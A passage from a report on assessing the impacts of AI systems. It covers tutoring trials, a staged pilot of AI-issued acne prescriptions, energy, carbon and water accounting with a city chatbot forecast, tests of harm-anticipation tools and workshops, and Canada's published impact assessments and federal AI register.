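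These trials also show two ways a simulation can mislead. A school relying on ImpactBench's very low scores for learning would have expected an AI tutor to do harm, but the benchmark tested models without the learning modes that some products add. In Sierra Leone, 76% of Gemini's messages asked guiding questions and only 2% gave direct solutions. Khanmigo was also designed to guide pupils without giving answers, so it would probably do well on the same metrics. But simulated users always write back and keep pressing, while many pupils in Tennessee ignored the tutor.

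Trials take months, a weakness that simulations largely avoid. Google updated Gemini during the trial in Sierra Leone, and the Maryland assistant used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Newer models may explain things better, but that would not have helped the pupils who never asked for an explanation. Findings about how people use a tool may therefore stay relevant longer than findings about how well a particular model teaches.

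A university considering an AI tutor could use the earlier trials to decide what to watch for, such as falling participation, and then run its own trial in a few courses. Running a trial costs more than reading benchmark results, but the provost in Maryland learned of a possible loss this way before offering the assistant to the whole university.

### Models with no single setting

A general-purpose model has no single trial setting and no single false positive rate, so several organisations have to share its assessment.

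The model's developer can test tendencies that are likely to carry over from one product to another, such as flattery, giving in under pressure, or giving medical advice too freely. ImpactBench is best suited to this stage. The company that builds a product has to test again, because its instructions to the model, the memory it adds and its screen design can change the conversation. The school or clinic that uses the product then has to measure how its own pupils or patients do with it, compared with how they would have done with the teaching or care they would otherwise have had.

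Each organisation needs information from the one before it. A school can't interpret a fall in test scores if it doesn't know that the developer replaced the model in November. Organisations should also pass information back, since the school may be the first to notice that pupils ignore the tutor, and only the company can redesign it.

Some effects will still go undetected. Schiff and colleagues note that many harms come from numerous AI systems acting together over time. One tutoring app may not measurably change how often children ask a teacher for help, but an AI tutor in every subject might. Havrda and Rakova propose that governments, civil rights organisations and developers cooperate on a shared system of testing and monitoring. Such a system could track these combined effects, though someone would have to fund it and persuade competing companies to share data.

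### Benefits to some and harms to others

An average effect can hide large differences between people. In Sierra Leone, the effect rose by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each SD of prior maths ability. If the relationship is linear, a pupil 1 SD above average in prior ability would gain about 0.45 SD, while a pupil 1 SD below average would gain only about 0.06 SD. In Maryland, the estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students, although Liu and colleagues found limited evidence of differences between groups overall.

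Suppose a tutor raises the scores of 80 strong pupils by 0.3 SD each and lowers those of 20 weaker pupils by 0.4 SD each. The average gain is 0.16 SD, so a school that looked only at the average would adopt the tutor. The gains total 24 SD and the losses 8 SD, so the school would reject the tutor if it thought a loss to a weaker pupil mattered more than three times as much as an equal gain to a stronger one. No trial can determine how much more such a loss matters, but calculating this threshold shows the governors and parents exactly what they disagree about.

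It's often better to look first for a way to avoid the trade-off. The school could offer the tutor only to the pupils who gain from it, or give the others more time with a teacher. If the school then finds that the weaker pupils no longer lose anything, it doesn't need to agree on how to weigh gains against losses, though it may still worry about the widening gap.

Trade-offs between different kinds of benefit are harder to calculate. With the assistant for parents, a child might read better but spend two hours less each week with a parent, and reading scores and hours have no common unit. Havrda and Rakova borrow a practice from regulatory impact assessment, setting out how costs and benefits fall on each group. A company could list these effects without adding them up, and ask parents whether they would accept the trade-off.

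What counts as a harm can also depend on the alternative. ImpactBench penalises a model for recommending medication without involving a clinician. The penalty makes sense when a stranger asks a chatbot about chest pain, but it is less clearly justified when someone with mild acne would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment.

### Staged release

Another way to gather evidence is to release a system in stages. Suppose a state runs a pilot in which an AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. To limit the risk, the state lets the AI choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and physicians' checks become lighter in three stages:

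| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription, so patients face little more risk than in an ordinary online consultation. This stage measures how often the physician disagrees with the AI, but not how patients would fare without the physician's check. Reviewing decisions afterwards comes closer to measuring that, but by then a patient may already have used the wrong cream.

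The number of patients limits what each stage can show. If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, it could be as high as about 0.6%. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 60% chance of not appearing among the first 500. These limits may be acceptable for acne creams, but a similar pilot for heart drugs would need far more patients at each stage.

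Acne treatments also take weeks to work, so if 500 patients signed up in a fortnight, the physicians would reach the third stage before knowing whether anyone's skin had improved. A minimum waiting time between stages would solve this. Patient numbers alone also don't justify loosening the checks. If a physician had rejected 15 of the first 100 prescriptions, it would be sensible to fix the system and restart the stage.

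The three stages mainly test for harm. To measure benefit, the state would need to know what patients would otherwise have done, since some would have seen a doctor and others would have gone untreated. It could offer a random half of willing patients a prompt appointment with a doctor instead of the AI, and compare the two groups' skin, side effects and costs after three months. Comparing the AI with no treatment would make it look better, but would be fair only for patients who had no realistic chance of seeing a doctor.

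## Accounts of energy, carbon and water

Electricity use, carbon dioxide emissions and water use have physical units, so an assessor can measure them more exactly than an AI system's effect on pupils' learning or applicants' dignity. Two engineers who read the same meter should record the same number of kilowatt-hours. They can also add and average their readings, which they couldn't do with ratings of "low" and "high". But they may disagree about which readings belong to a particular AI service, and they have no readings before launch.

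The usual method is life-cycle accounting, which follows a product from raw materials to waste. An AI system's life cycle has four stages:

- making the hardware, from mining metals to building servers and data centres;
- training the model;
- using it, which includes computing answers, cooling the machines and keeping spare ones ready;
- disposing of the equipment.

Estimates of emissions from hardware disposal are scarce, and a leading industry method for hardware leaves disposal out, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper led by the carbon accounting firm Watershed.

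### The basic calculation

In the use stage, energy is the computers' power draw multiplied by running time and by the data centre's overhead. The overhead is the centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. Emissions are energy multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity, the weight of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour.

Suppose a server draws 8 kilowatts for half an hour in a data centre with an overhead of 1.1, on a grid with the US average intensity of 341 grams:

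- energy = 8 kW × 0.5 h × 1.1 = 4.4 kWh
- emissions = 4.4 kWh × 341 g/kWh = 1,500 g

If the server answers 10,000 prompts in that time, each accounts for 0.44 watt-hours (Wh) and 0.15 grams. If it answers only 1,000, each accounts for several times as much. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, found that widely cited estimates overstated the energy per query of large services by 4 to 20 times because they ignored techniques such as handling many prompts at once.

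### What companies have disclosed

Google has published the most detailed account of the use stage. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the power drawn by the machines behind the Gemini app. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh. Of this, the AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the ordinary processors and memory 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and data centre overhead about 0.02 Wh each.

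The French developer Mistral AI covered more of the life cycle in its analysis of its model Large 2. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), which summarises that analysis, puts the model's footprint at 20,400 tonnes of greenhouse gases and 281,000 cubic metres of water by January 2025, after 18 months of use. The analysis also counted the depletion of metals and minerals, and Mistral published separate figures for a single reply.

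| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt | Reply of 400 tokens (word fragments) |
| Greenhouse gases | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Electricity | Credits the company's clean energy purchases | Uses the local grid's intensity |
| Making the hardware | Included in the carbon figure | Included |
| Training | Excluded | Included in the model's total |
| Outside review | None | Two consultancies |

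Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, complains that Mistral did not publish separate figures for training and use. Carbone 4, the consultancy that did the analysis, reports in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* that hardware manufacturing accounts for a significant share of the footprint but is hard to measure, and asks chip companies such as Nvidia for better data.

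Newer disclosures mostly cover whole companies. In 2026 Google still cites the May 2025 prompt figure and warns that it may change as models and users change. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's total electricity use rose 37% in 2025, its water consumption 34% and its emissions 18%. Other companies' disclosures have different gaps. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) reports that Microsoft has begun to publish water and power metrics for individual data centres, while Amazon does not disclose its electricity use.

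### How accounting choices change the result

Mistral's reply appears to emit about 35 times as much as Google's prompt. Part of the gap comes from accounting, though the models and answer lengths also differ. Google's clean energy purchases reduced the carbon intensity it reports for 2024 from 345 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. At 345 grams, its median prompt would emit about 0.09 grams instead of 0.03, and Mistral's reply would emit 12 times as much.

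The choice can matter even more for training. The Watershed paper cites Meta's figures for its Llama 3.3 model, which were 11,390 tonnes based on the local grid's carbon intensity and zero after clean energy purchases. The purchases may lead to new wind and solar farms, but Carbone 4 argues that current rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up decarbonisation. The Watershed paper recommends reporting both figures, which at least lets readers see how much depends on the purchases.

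Both figures describe electricity that already exists, but the effect of building a data centre depends on which power plants will run or be built because of it. Suppose the local grid averages 341 grams per kilowatt-hour, but the extra demand leads a company to build a gas plant that emits 450 grams. The marginal figure, 450, is then a better measure of the decision's effect. If the demand instead leads to new solar panels and batteries, the marginal figure could be well below the average. In principle, the marginal figure suits an impact assessment better, because an impact is a difference between two outcomes, but it depends on a forecast of what others will build. About 30% of planned US data centre capacity is to come with its own power generation, and nearly three-quarters of that would burn gas.

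The boundary also affects the energy figure. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the AI chips, in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, the median prompt used 0.10 Wh, less than half the full figure. Google's water figure covers the water that evaporates when it cools its machines, but not the water that power stations use. Axios reports a calculation by the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao that, in Meta's 2025 disclosures, this indirect use was about 24 times as large as use at the data centres. If the same ratio applied to Google, which nobody outside the company can check, a prompt would use about 6.5 millilitres in total instead of 0.26.

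Google reports a median because a few very demanding prompts would pull up the mean. A median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt but not for estimating a total. Google's method is also unusual in that it ranks models by their average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. If nine prompts in ten went to a model averaging 0.24 Wh and the tenth to one averaging 4 Wh, Google would report 0.24 Wh, but the mean would be 0.62 Wh.

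Oviedo and colleagues' estimates show the same effect. Their median for a large model is 0.31 Wh per query, which would give 0.31 gigawatt-hours for a billion queries. They estimate 0.7 gigawatt-hours for that many, partly because they include spare machines and networking, and partly because long answers raise the mean to a little over 0.5 Wh.

### A forecast for a city's chatbot

Suppose a city plans a chatbot to answer residents' questions about parking, rubbish collection and benefits. It expects 20,000 prompts a day. Oviedo and colleagues' total works out at 0.7 Wh per query, so with the US average grid the forecast is:

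- 20,000 × 0.7 Wh = 14 kWh a day
- 14 kWh × 365 = 5,110 kWh a year
- 5,110 kWh × 341 g/kWh = 1.7 tonnes a year

This is about a tenth of an average American's annual emissions. The city should add a share of the emissions from making the hardware and training the model. The Watershed paper assumes that training emits 10,000 tonnes and that the model processes 100 trillion tokens before the developer retires it, which comes to 0.1 kilograms per million tokens. At 800 tokens a prompt, the chatbot's share of the training emissions would be about 0.6 tonnes a year, and its share of the hardware emissions about 0.1 tonnes. If the developer replaced the model after it had processed a tenth as many tokens, the training share would be 5.8 tonnes, more than all the chatbot's other emissions combined. Developers do not publish the number of tokens their leading models process.

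The city might also offer an AI agent that can complete a benefit application. An agent works in many steps and usually rereads its earlier work at each one. For *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published by The Climate Brink, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather logged his use of a coding agent for eight weeks. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of which were stored context that the agent reread. His best estimate of the energy used is 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt. At published chatbot rates, the same prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh.

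Hausfather is an unusually heavy user. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction, mainly because Anthropic doesn't publish how much energy its models use per token. According to The Climate Brink, the Watershed paper gives a range of 50 to 500 Wh for an agent task. The table uses 50 Wh for a short task and 150 Wh for a long one, and includes only electricity.

| Use of the service | kWh a year | Tonnes a year |
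|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chat prompts a day | 511 | 0.17 |
| 20,000 chat prompts a day (the plan) | 5,110 | 1.7 |
| 200,000 chat prompts a day | 51,100 | 17 |
| The plan, but one request in ten is a short agent task | 41,100 | 14 |
| The plan, but one request in ten is a long agent task | 114,100 | 39 |
| The plan, but every request is a long agent task | 1,095,000 | 373 |

Physical uncertainties are smaller. The middle half of Oviedo and colleagues' estimates of the energy used by a large model's query runs from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh, about a fourfold range, and the carbon intensity of electricity differs about fivefold between US regions. The provider could settle both by disclosing its meter readings and the location of its servers. There are no such records of how residents will use the service, because it doesn't exist yet.

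The number of tokens an agent will use on a task is especially hard to predict. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. For a given problem, the run with the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run with the fewest, and sometimes 30 times as many. Experts' difficulty ratings predicted token use only weakly. All the models underestimated their own token use when asked to forecast it, and the correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39.

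The software around the model also affects resource use. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a test in which engineers removed 38.4% of the tokens that an agent received from its tools. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra steps to recover the missing context.

The city would do better to run a pilot for a few weeks and log the tokens. It would have to check for duplicates, since the logs in Hausfather's case repeated entries, and adding them all up would have more than doubled the total. The city could also control some of the use it is trying to forecast by limiting the number of steps an agent takes, sending simple questions to a smaller model, or offering an ordinary web form for common applications. It could publish a range instead of a single figure and agree to reassess if use exceeded, say, 100 kWh a day.

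### What assessments and reporting rules ask for

Most impact assessments require far less than this. Canada's questionnaire has departments rate a system's effect on the environment. The list in Article 27 of the EU AI Act has no environmental item, and ISO/IEC 42005 lets the organisation set the thresholds. Lee and colleagues combine environmental well-being with human and social well-being in one of their eight principles. The Rismani review found few published measures of sustainability.

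In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) describe an audit method in which outside assessors interview a project's team about its environmental, social and economic impacts. They put environmental goals first because society and the economy depend on a habitable planet, but they designed the method for systems already in use.

Accounting standards are more precise about method. Mistral followed the international standards for life-cycle analysis and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used rules for corporate emissions. *Managing AI's Environmental Impacts*, by the sustainability advisory group BSR, recommends starting from such rules because methods specific to AI are still developing. None of them sets a limit on acceptable emissions for a system such as a city chatbot.

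Reporting laws mostly apply to companies as a whole. Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026) describes a California law that began to take effect in November 2026. Companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) reports that a court ruling may make it harder to track AI's full footprint, including suppliers. In the EU, revised standards that apply from 2027 ask companies, where relevant, to report separately the emissions from cloud and data centre services they buy. This would give buyers a reason to demand figures from AI providers, and those figures could help the next city that has to make a forecast.

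### Effects outside the figures

Annual totals don't show where water was used, though a litre matters more in a desert than beside a large lake. Google has argued that a global average would hide its efforts to limit water use in places at high risk of shortage. It plans to cool new data centres in those places with air, which saves local water but generally takes more electricity. Google also reports in its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) that its conservation projects replenished about 78% of the fresh water it consumed in 2025. Water restored to one river basin does not help another, so an assessor needs figures for each site and season.

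Efficiency can also increase demand. The energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, yet the company's electricity use kept growing. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, but cheaper computing makes new uses, such as agents, affordable. The city's residents might ask a free chatbot questions they would never have phoned about.

Counting emissions avoided elsewhere could make the chatbot's carbon account look much better. A typical American petrol car emits about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide a mile, so a five-mile round trip to the city's offices emits 2 kilograms. The planned chatbot would offset the emissions from its electricity if it prevented two or three such trips a day. If one request in ten went to a long agent task, it would have to prevent 53 trips a day. The city could survey residents about how they would otherwise have got an answer,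 but the result would be much less certain than a meter reading.

Google estimates that nine of its products, including thermostats and route planning, helped others cut emissions by 41 million tonnes in 2025. Such estimates depend on what people would have done without the products. A fair account would also include uses of AI that increase emissions. Carbone 4 suggests that technology companies disclose what share of their customers' business is green. Züger and colleagues doubt that anyone can calculate a net balance for AI worldwide, and recommend weighing benefits and burdens case by case.

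## Experiments and pilots that test the assessment itself

Forecasts of harm to people are harder to check than forecasts of a chatbot's electricity use, which a city can compare with a meter reading a year later. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. Some researchers have begun to collect that evidence by testing the assessments themselves.

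### Generated examples of harm

An early experiment, *AHA!* ("Anticipating Harms of AI"; Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a software tool could help people think of harms. The user describes a planned system, such as software that screens job applicants, and lists the errors it might make. A language model suggests whom the system could affect, such as applicants, their families and the hiring manager. The tool then writes a short unfinished story for each combination of person and error. In one, the reader is an applicant whom the software has wrongly judged unqualified, and must complete the sentence "you may be harmed because".

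In 2022 the researchers gave such stories, for five imaginary systems, to 98 crowd workers and to GPT-3, a language model now many generations old. They threw out and replaced about 40% of the crowd's responses, mostly because people were rushing or not paying attention. They judged only 7% of the final 4,113 answers, from the crowd and GPT-3 together, meaningless.

The type of error affected the answers. Answers from both people and GPT-3 more often described harm to how a group is represented when software failed to detect toxic messages, and more often described lost jobs and opportunities when it wrongly identified someone as having written them. An assessor who asks only what happens "if the system makes a mistake" could easily miss one of these harms.

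For the hiring system, the crowd identified an average of 11.1 kinds of harm per affected party, GPT-3 identified 10.9, and the two combined identified 13.6. The combination also produced more kinds of harm than either source alone for the other four systems. But each source completed every story three times, so the combined list drew on six answers per story instead of three. The extra answers may account for some of the gain, and a comparison with six answers from one source would have shown how much.

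Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine professionals, seven of them from the same large technology company. The professionals reported finding harms that they believed they would not have thought of themselves, but this finding rests on their own judgment rather than a comparison with professionals who worked without the tool. They also warned that the tool could replace the difficulty of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. This concern is plausible because the tool produces about 800 examples per system.

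The crowd workers were lay people, and of those who answered a question about past harm, only 15% thought an AI system had ever harmed them. In related studies, lay people write longer scenarios about life with a future system, and researchers sort the harms they describe. These scenarios can raise concerns that experts leave out, such as a loss of trust in institutions, but vivid detail doesn't make a scenario more likely to come true.

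*ECHO* (2025) pairs each affected group with each type of AI bias, has a language model write a story for each pair, and asks both people and language models to choose the resulting harms from a list. The list makes their answers easy to compare but is less likely to reveal a harm its designers didn't think of.

*Farsight* (2024) makes the exercise part of developers' ordinary work. While a developer writes instructions for a language model, the tool suggests possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit or add to. According to *RiskLens* (2026), it also finds reports of past incidents involving similar instructions. Its designers hoped that taking an active part would teach developers to identify harms on their own. Testing this would require taking the tool away and checking which harms developers still identified.

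### Workshops with and without AI help

Some newer work does compare people who have help with people who don't. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia ran ten workshops with 54 people in Britain. Teams of four to seven listed the benefits and risks of an imaginary system and proposed ways to reduce the risks. Six teams considered a chatbot companion for emotional support, and four considered AI for monitoring and allocating donated kidneys. Half the teams had an AI tool that gave hints on request, grouped their notes and looked up real incidents.

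| Ideas produced | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48% more ideas, but only 20% more risks. About half of the extra ideas were benefits. Raters found these teams' risks slightly more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 on a five-point scale) and slightly more severe. For the kidney system, the ratings differed little, but teams with AI proposed twice as many ways to reduce risks, and raters thought these measures were somewhat more effective. The researchers suggest that the AI may help less with tasks that need deep expertise.

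These results are less certain than the number of ideas suggests. The chatbot teams used three brainstorming methods and the kidney teams used two, each with and without AI, so across the ten workshops each combination had only one team. One talkative or experienced team could account for much of a difference between combinations. The participants were also volunteers who had not built either system, and each team met once for less than two hours.

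Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI tool. Its suggestions were mostly about what the model could do wrong, while people thought more about long-term effects and effects on society. A team that let the tool write the whole assessment might miss some of the most important risks. Many teams turned to the tool when time was short, and one participant noticed that people were less critical of its suggestions then.

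After the chatbot workshops, people who had used the AI aid felt less anxious and more confident about assessing risks. They were also more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend (2.74 against 1.97 on a five-point scale). Confidence may help a team deal with a problem it has found, but the AI aid could also have made people too comfortable with a risky product. The study had no independent measure of the chatbot's safety, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

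### Better forms and better reports

The form can also influence what assessors think. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), students played roles in an organisation and completed one of three existing forms. They assessed either a general video chatbot or one that would conduct first interviews with job candidates. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) reports that the exercise changed the students' views of the risks and of who was responsible for preventing harm. Students playing a role have no launch date or sales target, so the effect on a real product team could be smaller.

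Bogucka and colleagues designed a new report template with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts, and revised it until new participants reported no more significant problems. The template has five parts: the system and its intended use, risks, ways to reduce them, benefits, and governance. It divides risks into those from the technology, from people's interaction with it, and from its wider effects on society and the environment. The practitioners had found it hard to imagine realistic risks under the headings "individuals", "groups" and "societies", which laws and standards use.

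The researchers tested the template by using it to write a report on an AI app for meetings. Eight practitioners from the company that developed the app and five compliance experts read this report and a baseline report, then rated both on twelve statements. They found the new report more complete and broader in scope. They rated the two reports about equally easy to use, and the new one seemed only slightly more suitable for other AI systems.

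The comparison mainly tested presentation. Both reports described the same app and risks, and the baseline differed mostly in its headings, its use of full sentences and its lack of a list of benefits. Readers could judge which report was clearer or seemed more complete, but the study did not test whether a team filling in the new template would discover more harms.

The readers may not have been independent either. The researchers number the eight practitioners as new participants, but the published table lists the same ages, genders, specialities and years of experience for them as for the first eight people who helped design the template. This may be a copying error. If it isn't, more than half of the readers rated a form they had helped design.

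One practitioner said the risks section, which cited specific articles of the EU AI Act, was enough to convince them that the app was high-risk. Citations help readers check a claim, but they can also make a doubtful claim more persuasive. A future test could plant a few errors in a report, such as a risk that cites the wrong article, and count how many readers of each template notice them.

### Agreement between assessors

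Five raters scored each workshop idea, and Govers and colleagues measured how closely they agreed. Agreement on different parts of the exercise ranged from 0.69 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means that everyone ranks the ideas in the same order.

This is fairly strong agreement, but only about the order of the scores. Suppose one rater scores the severity of three risks as 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them as 3, 4 and 5. They agree perfectly on this measure but disagree about how severe every risk is. If a company must stop the launch when a risk scores 4, only the second rater's scores would stop it. The actual raters were also judging short notes, which is much easier than assessing a whole system from documents and interviews.

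A better test would have two teams separately assess the same system, using the same form and evidence, and compare their ratings. The researchers would have to allow for agreement by chance. If each team rated 80% of risks as "low" and the rest as "high" at random, the teams would still agree on 68% of them. The researchers should also compare the lists of risks, since two teams could agree on every risk they both found and still each miss risks that the other listed.

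None of the studies described here reports such a test of a complete assessment. Govers and colleagues had several teams assess the same chatbot, but they reported the number and quality of the teams' ideas, not how much their lists overlapped. Three of the six experts Kim and colleagues interviewed thought differences in professionals' skill or judgement could cause errors, and one of them said the consequences could be "quite severe".

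### Whether projects change

Someone who rates a form as useful may still build the same product. Most of the people in the studies above had no project at stake, and many had volunteered because the subject interested them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is about "non-champions", practitioners who see no reason to do responsible AI work. A company that makes assessments compulsory will require many non-champions to complete them, and it can't assume they will respond as the volunteers did.

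Making funding or access to data depend on an assessment can give it some force. At Stanford University, researchers applying to a large AI grant programme had to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they could receive funding. They described their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them, and a panel responded. In the first year, 2020–21, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. In the organisers' survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to take part again.

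This is more direct evidence than a rating of usefulness, but it still relies on what researchers said about a process that controlled their funding. The organisers could have asked outsiders to compare the proposals from before and after review without telling them which was which. Even a clear change in a proposal would not show that the project did less harm, because some changes affect only the wording.

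The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, designed a similar condition in 2022 for access to medical images held by the National Health Service (NHS). Applicants would first assess their own project, then discuss it with patients and members of the public, and a committee would consider the result when deciding whether to release the data. Bogucka and colleagues note that the institute developed its template by interviewing potential users from companies, researchers and experts on impact assessment. The NHS announced a trial, which could be used to compare the risks that applicants listed alone with those they listed after meeting patients.

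In a prototype developed by Kim and colleagues, outside assessors interview everyone from senior managers to the people a system affects, and examine the system's data, code and documents. For each stage of the project, they grade both how the team worked and what it produced on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", then recommend improvements.

The researchers tried this on two real systems. One tagged documents for a large private firm, which had already retired it. The other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still being tested. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second.

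The interviews revealed that the firm had started its project largely because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. A designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". A staff member who would use the housing tool wanted to know how it would affect people later on but had no way to find out. Asking about purpose and need at the start might have saved the firm the cost of the project.

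The trial came too late to change the firm's system and did not follow the housing tool long enough to see whether anyone acted on the findings. The researchers did not collect data on how either system performed, so they tested mainly the part of the method that concerns how teams work. They did not interview anyone who needed housing. One expert they consulted could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

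Kim and colleagues describe a proper test, in which researchers would assign projects at random to use the method or not, help the organisations carry out the recommendations, and follow the systems over several years. This would be expensive, but a regulator introducing compulsory assessments anyway could do something similar by starting with a random half of the organisations.

Züger and colleagues plan to apply their interview-based audit method to 15 projects. Each audit includes at least four interviews, covering 218 questions, and the researchers rate the answers on a five-point scale. They had completed two audits by January 2026. Züger told her interviewer, Döbereiner, in *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple* that both audits examined projects by established non-governmental organisations, one on fighting disinformation and one on how people form political opinions.

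The researchers have published their first results, according to *Impact AI*, the project page of HIIG, the Berlin internet institute where they work. Their report covers the strengths of Full Fact AI, software that helps journalists find claims worth checking, and ways it could be improved. The institute plans about three cases a year until 2029.

Organisations apply to take part, and their systems must already be in use and be publicly described as serving society or sustainability. The results will therefore provide little evidence about companies that would rather not be examined, or about assessment before launch. The researchers could still learn whether advice changes projects by returning a year later and checking which recommendations each team followed.

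The method is also changing as the cases accumulate. In January, Züger and colleagues described 32 rating criteria and argued that using the same criteria would keep the audits comparable. HIIG now lists 25, so the researchers may need to rate the early cases again before comparing them with later ones. They have also proposed describing a best and a worst case for each criterion, which should help different assessors give the same rating. In 2027 the institute will train outsiders to use the method, so it could have two of them rate the same project to see whether they agree.

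### Predicted harms and later incidents

Incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI, can be used to check whether harms were foreseen. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose. A language model labels each passage in a company's disclosures by who might be harmed, the type of harm and its source, using the same categories as for the incidents. It also records whether the passage concerns the company's own AI or somebody else's. The distinction matters because a bank can warn of criminals using AI without foreseeing that its own lending software might discriminate.

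Such a comparison can show which kinds of harm companies mention too rarely, but not whether an assessment of a particular system was right, because a general warning about "bias" would match many different incidents. Companies also write disclosures for a different purpose from assessments and may leave out risks they discuss internally.

A single assessment is hard to test. Suppose an employer's assessment of a hiring tool lists 20 possible harms. Over the next two years, five harms come to light, and four of them were on the list. The list included 80% of the known harms, but only 20% of the harms on it came to light. A list of 800 harms, like those from AHA!, might include all five and still not help anyone decide what to fix first. Assessors should therefore rank the harms or give each a probability before launch.

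The assessment may have led the employer to prevent some of the 16 predicted harms that did not occur. A simple score would count these successes as false alarms. To allow for this, researchers would need to know what the employer changed and, ideally, what happened at similar employers that changed nothing.

Incident records are incomplete too. An applicant who never learns that software rejected them can't report it, and a small loss spread over thousands of people rarely makes the news. An assessment could predict such a harm correctly without any incident record to confirm it. Researchers would have to look for these harms directly, for example by sending test applications to an employer that uses the software.

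Many of the aids also use the incident records that would be needed to test them. The five systems in the AHA! study were based on real incidents, and Farsight and the workshop tool both show users reports of past ones. If a tool "predicts" an incident it has already retrieved, that is no evidence that it can foresee new ones. A fair test would record the assessments on a set date and compare them only with later incidents. Govers and colleagues already have suitable material, because their raters judged the likelihood of each chatbot risk, and people have kept using companion chatbots since the 2025 workshops.

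## Public records and case reports of systems in use

Public records cover organisations that were required to take part, whereas the experiments on impact assessment relied largely on volunteers. Anyone can use the records to count how many organisations followed the rules. Case reports cover only a few systems, but they describe what happened after an organisation assessed a system or failed to.

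### Canada's published assessments

Since April 2020, every new automated decision system in Canada's federal government has had to comply with the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Departments must complete the scored questionnaire and publish the result. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report which found that the only assessment submitted by then came from the Treasury Board itself.

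By spring 2024 departments had published 18 assessments, according to researchers writing in The Conversation. In August 2024 Kaye counted 22, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Departments have since added others, including an assessment of facial recognition in the passport programme that the immigration department posted on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* in August 2025.

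Whether 22 is a small number depends on how many systems needed an assessment. The researchers in The Conversation had compiled their own register of 303 AI applications in Canadian government agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 4% of these, or about 12, had a publicly available government assessment.

The true compliance rate could be far above 4%, because the directive covers only systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department doesn't have to assess a tool that only translates documents, for example. The 2020 deadline also applied to new systems, and some of the 303 may be older. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that departments have missed some assessments.

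Kaye reports that the published assessments are the main public source of information about the immigration department's automated systems. William Tao, an immigration lawyer, was surprised to find an extra document attached to the assessment of a tool that sorts applications for a youth work programme. The document helped lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants. Lawyers had previously asked for such documents with little success.

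### The federal AI register

In November 2025 the Canadian government launched a register of AI across the federal public service. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presents the register as a step towards public trust. It lists 409 systems at 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. Das and colleagues analysed every entry and found that about 86% of the systems are for government employees, 44% are still in development, and 39% are in production. Almost a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses.

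The researchers also found few completed impact assessments among the entries. The lack of an assessment may often be legitimate, since many of the systems are internal chatbots, search tools or unfinished projects, but some clearly affect the public. The border agency's SSAName3 helps to flag high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the register about how officers review its flags, so a traveller can't tell whether an officer may ignore a flag or whether it automatically leads to a search.

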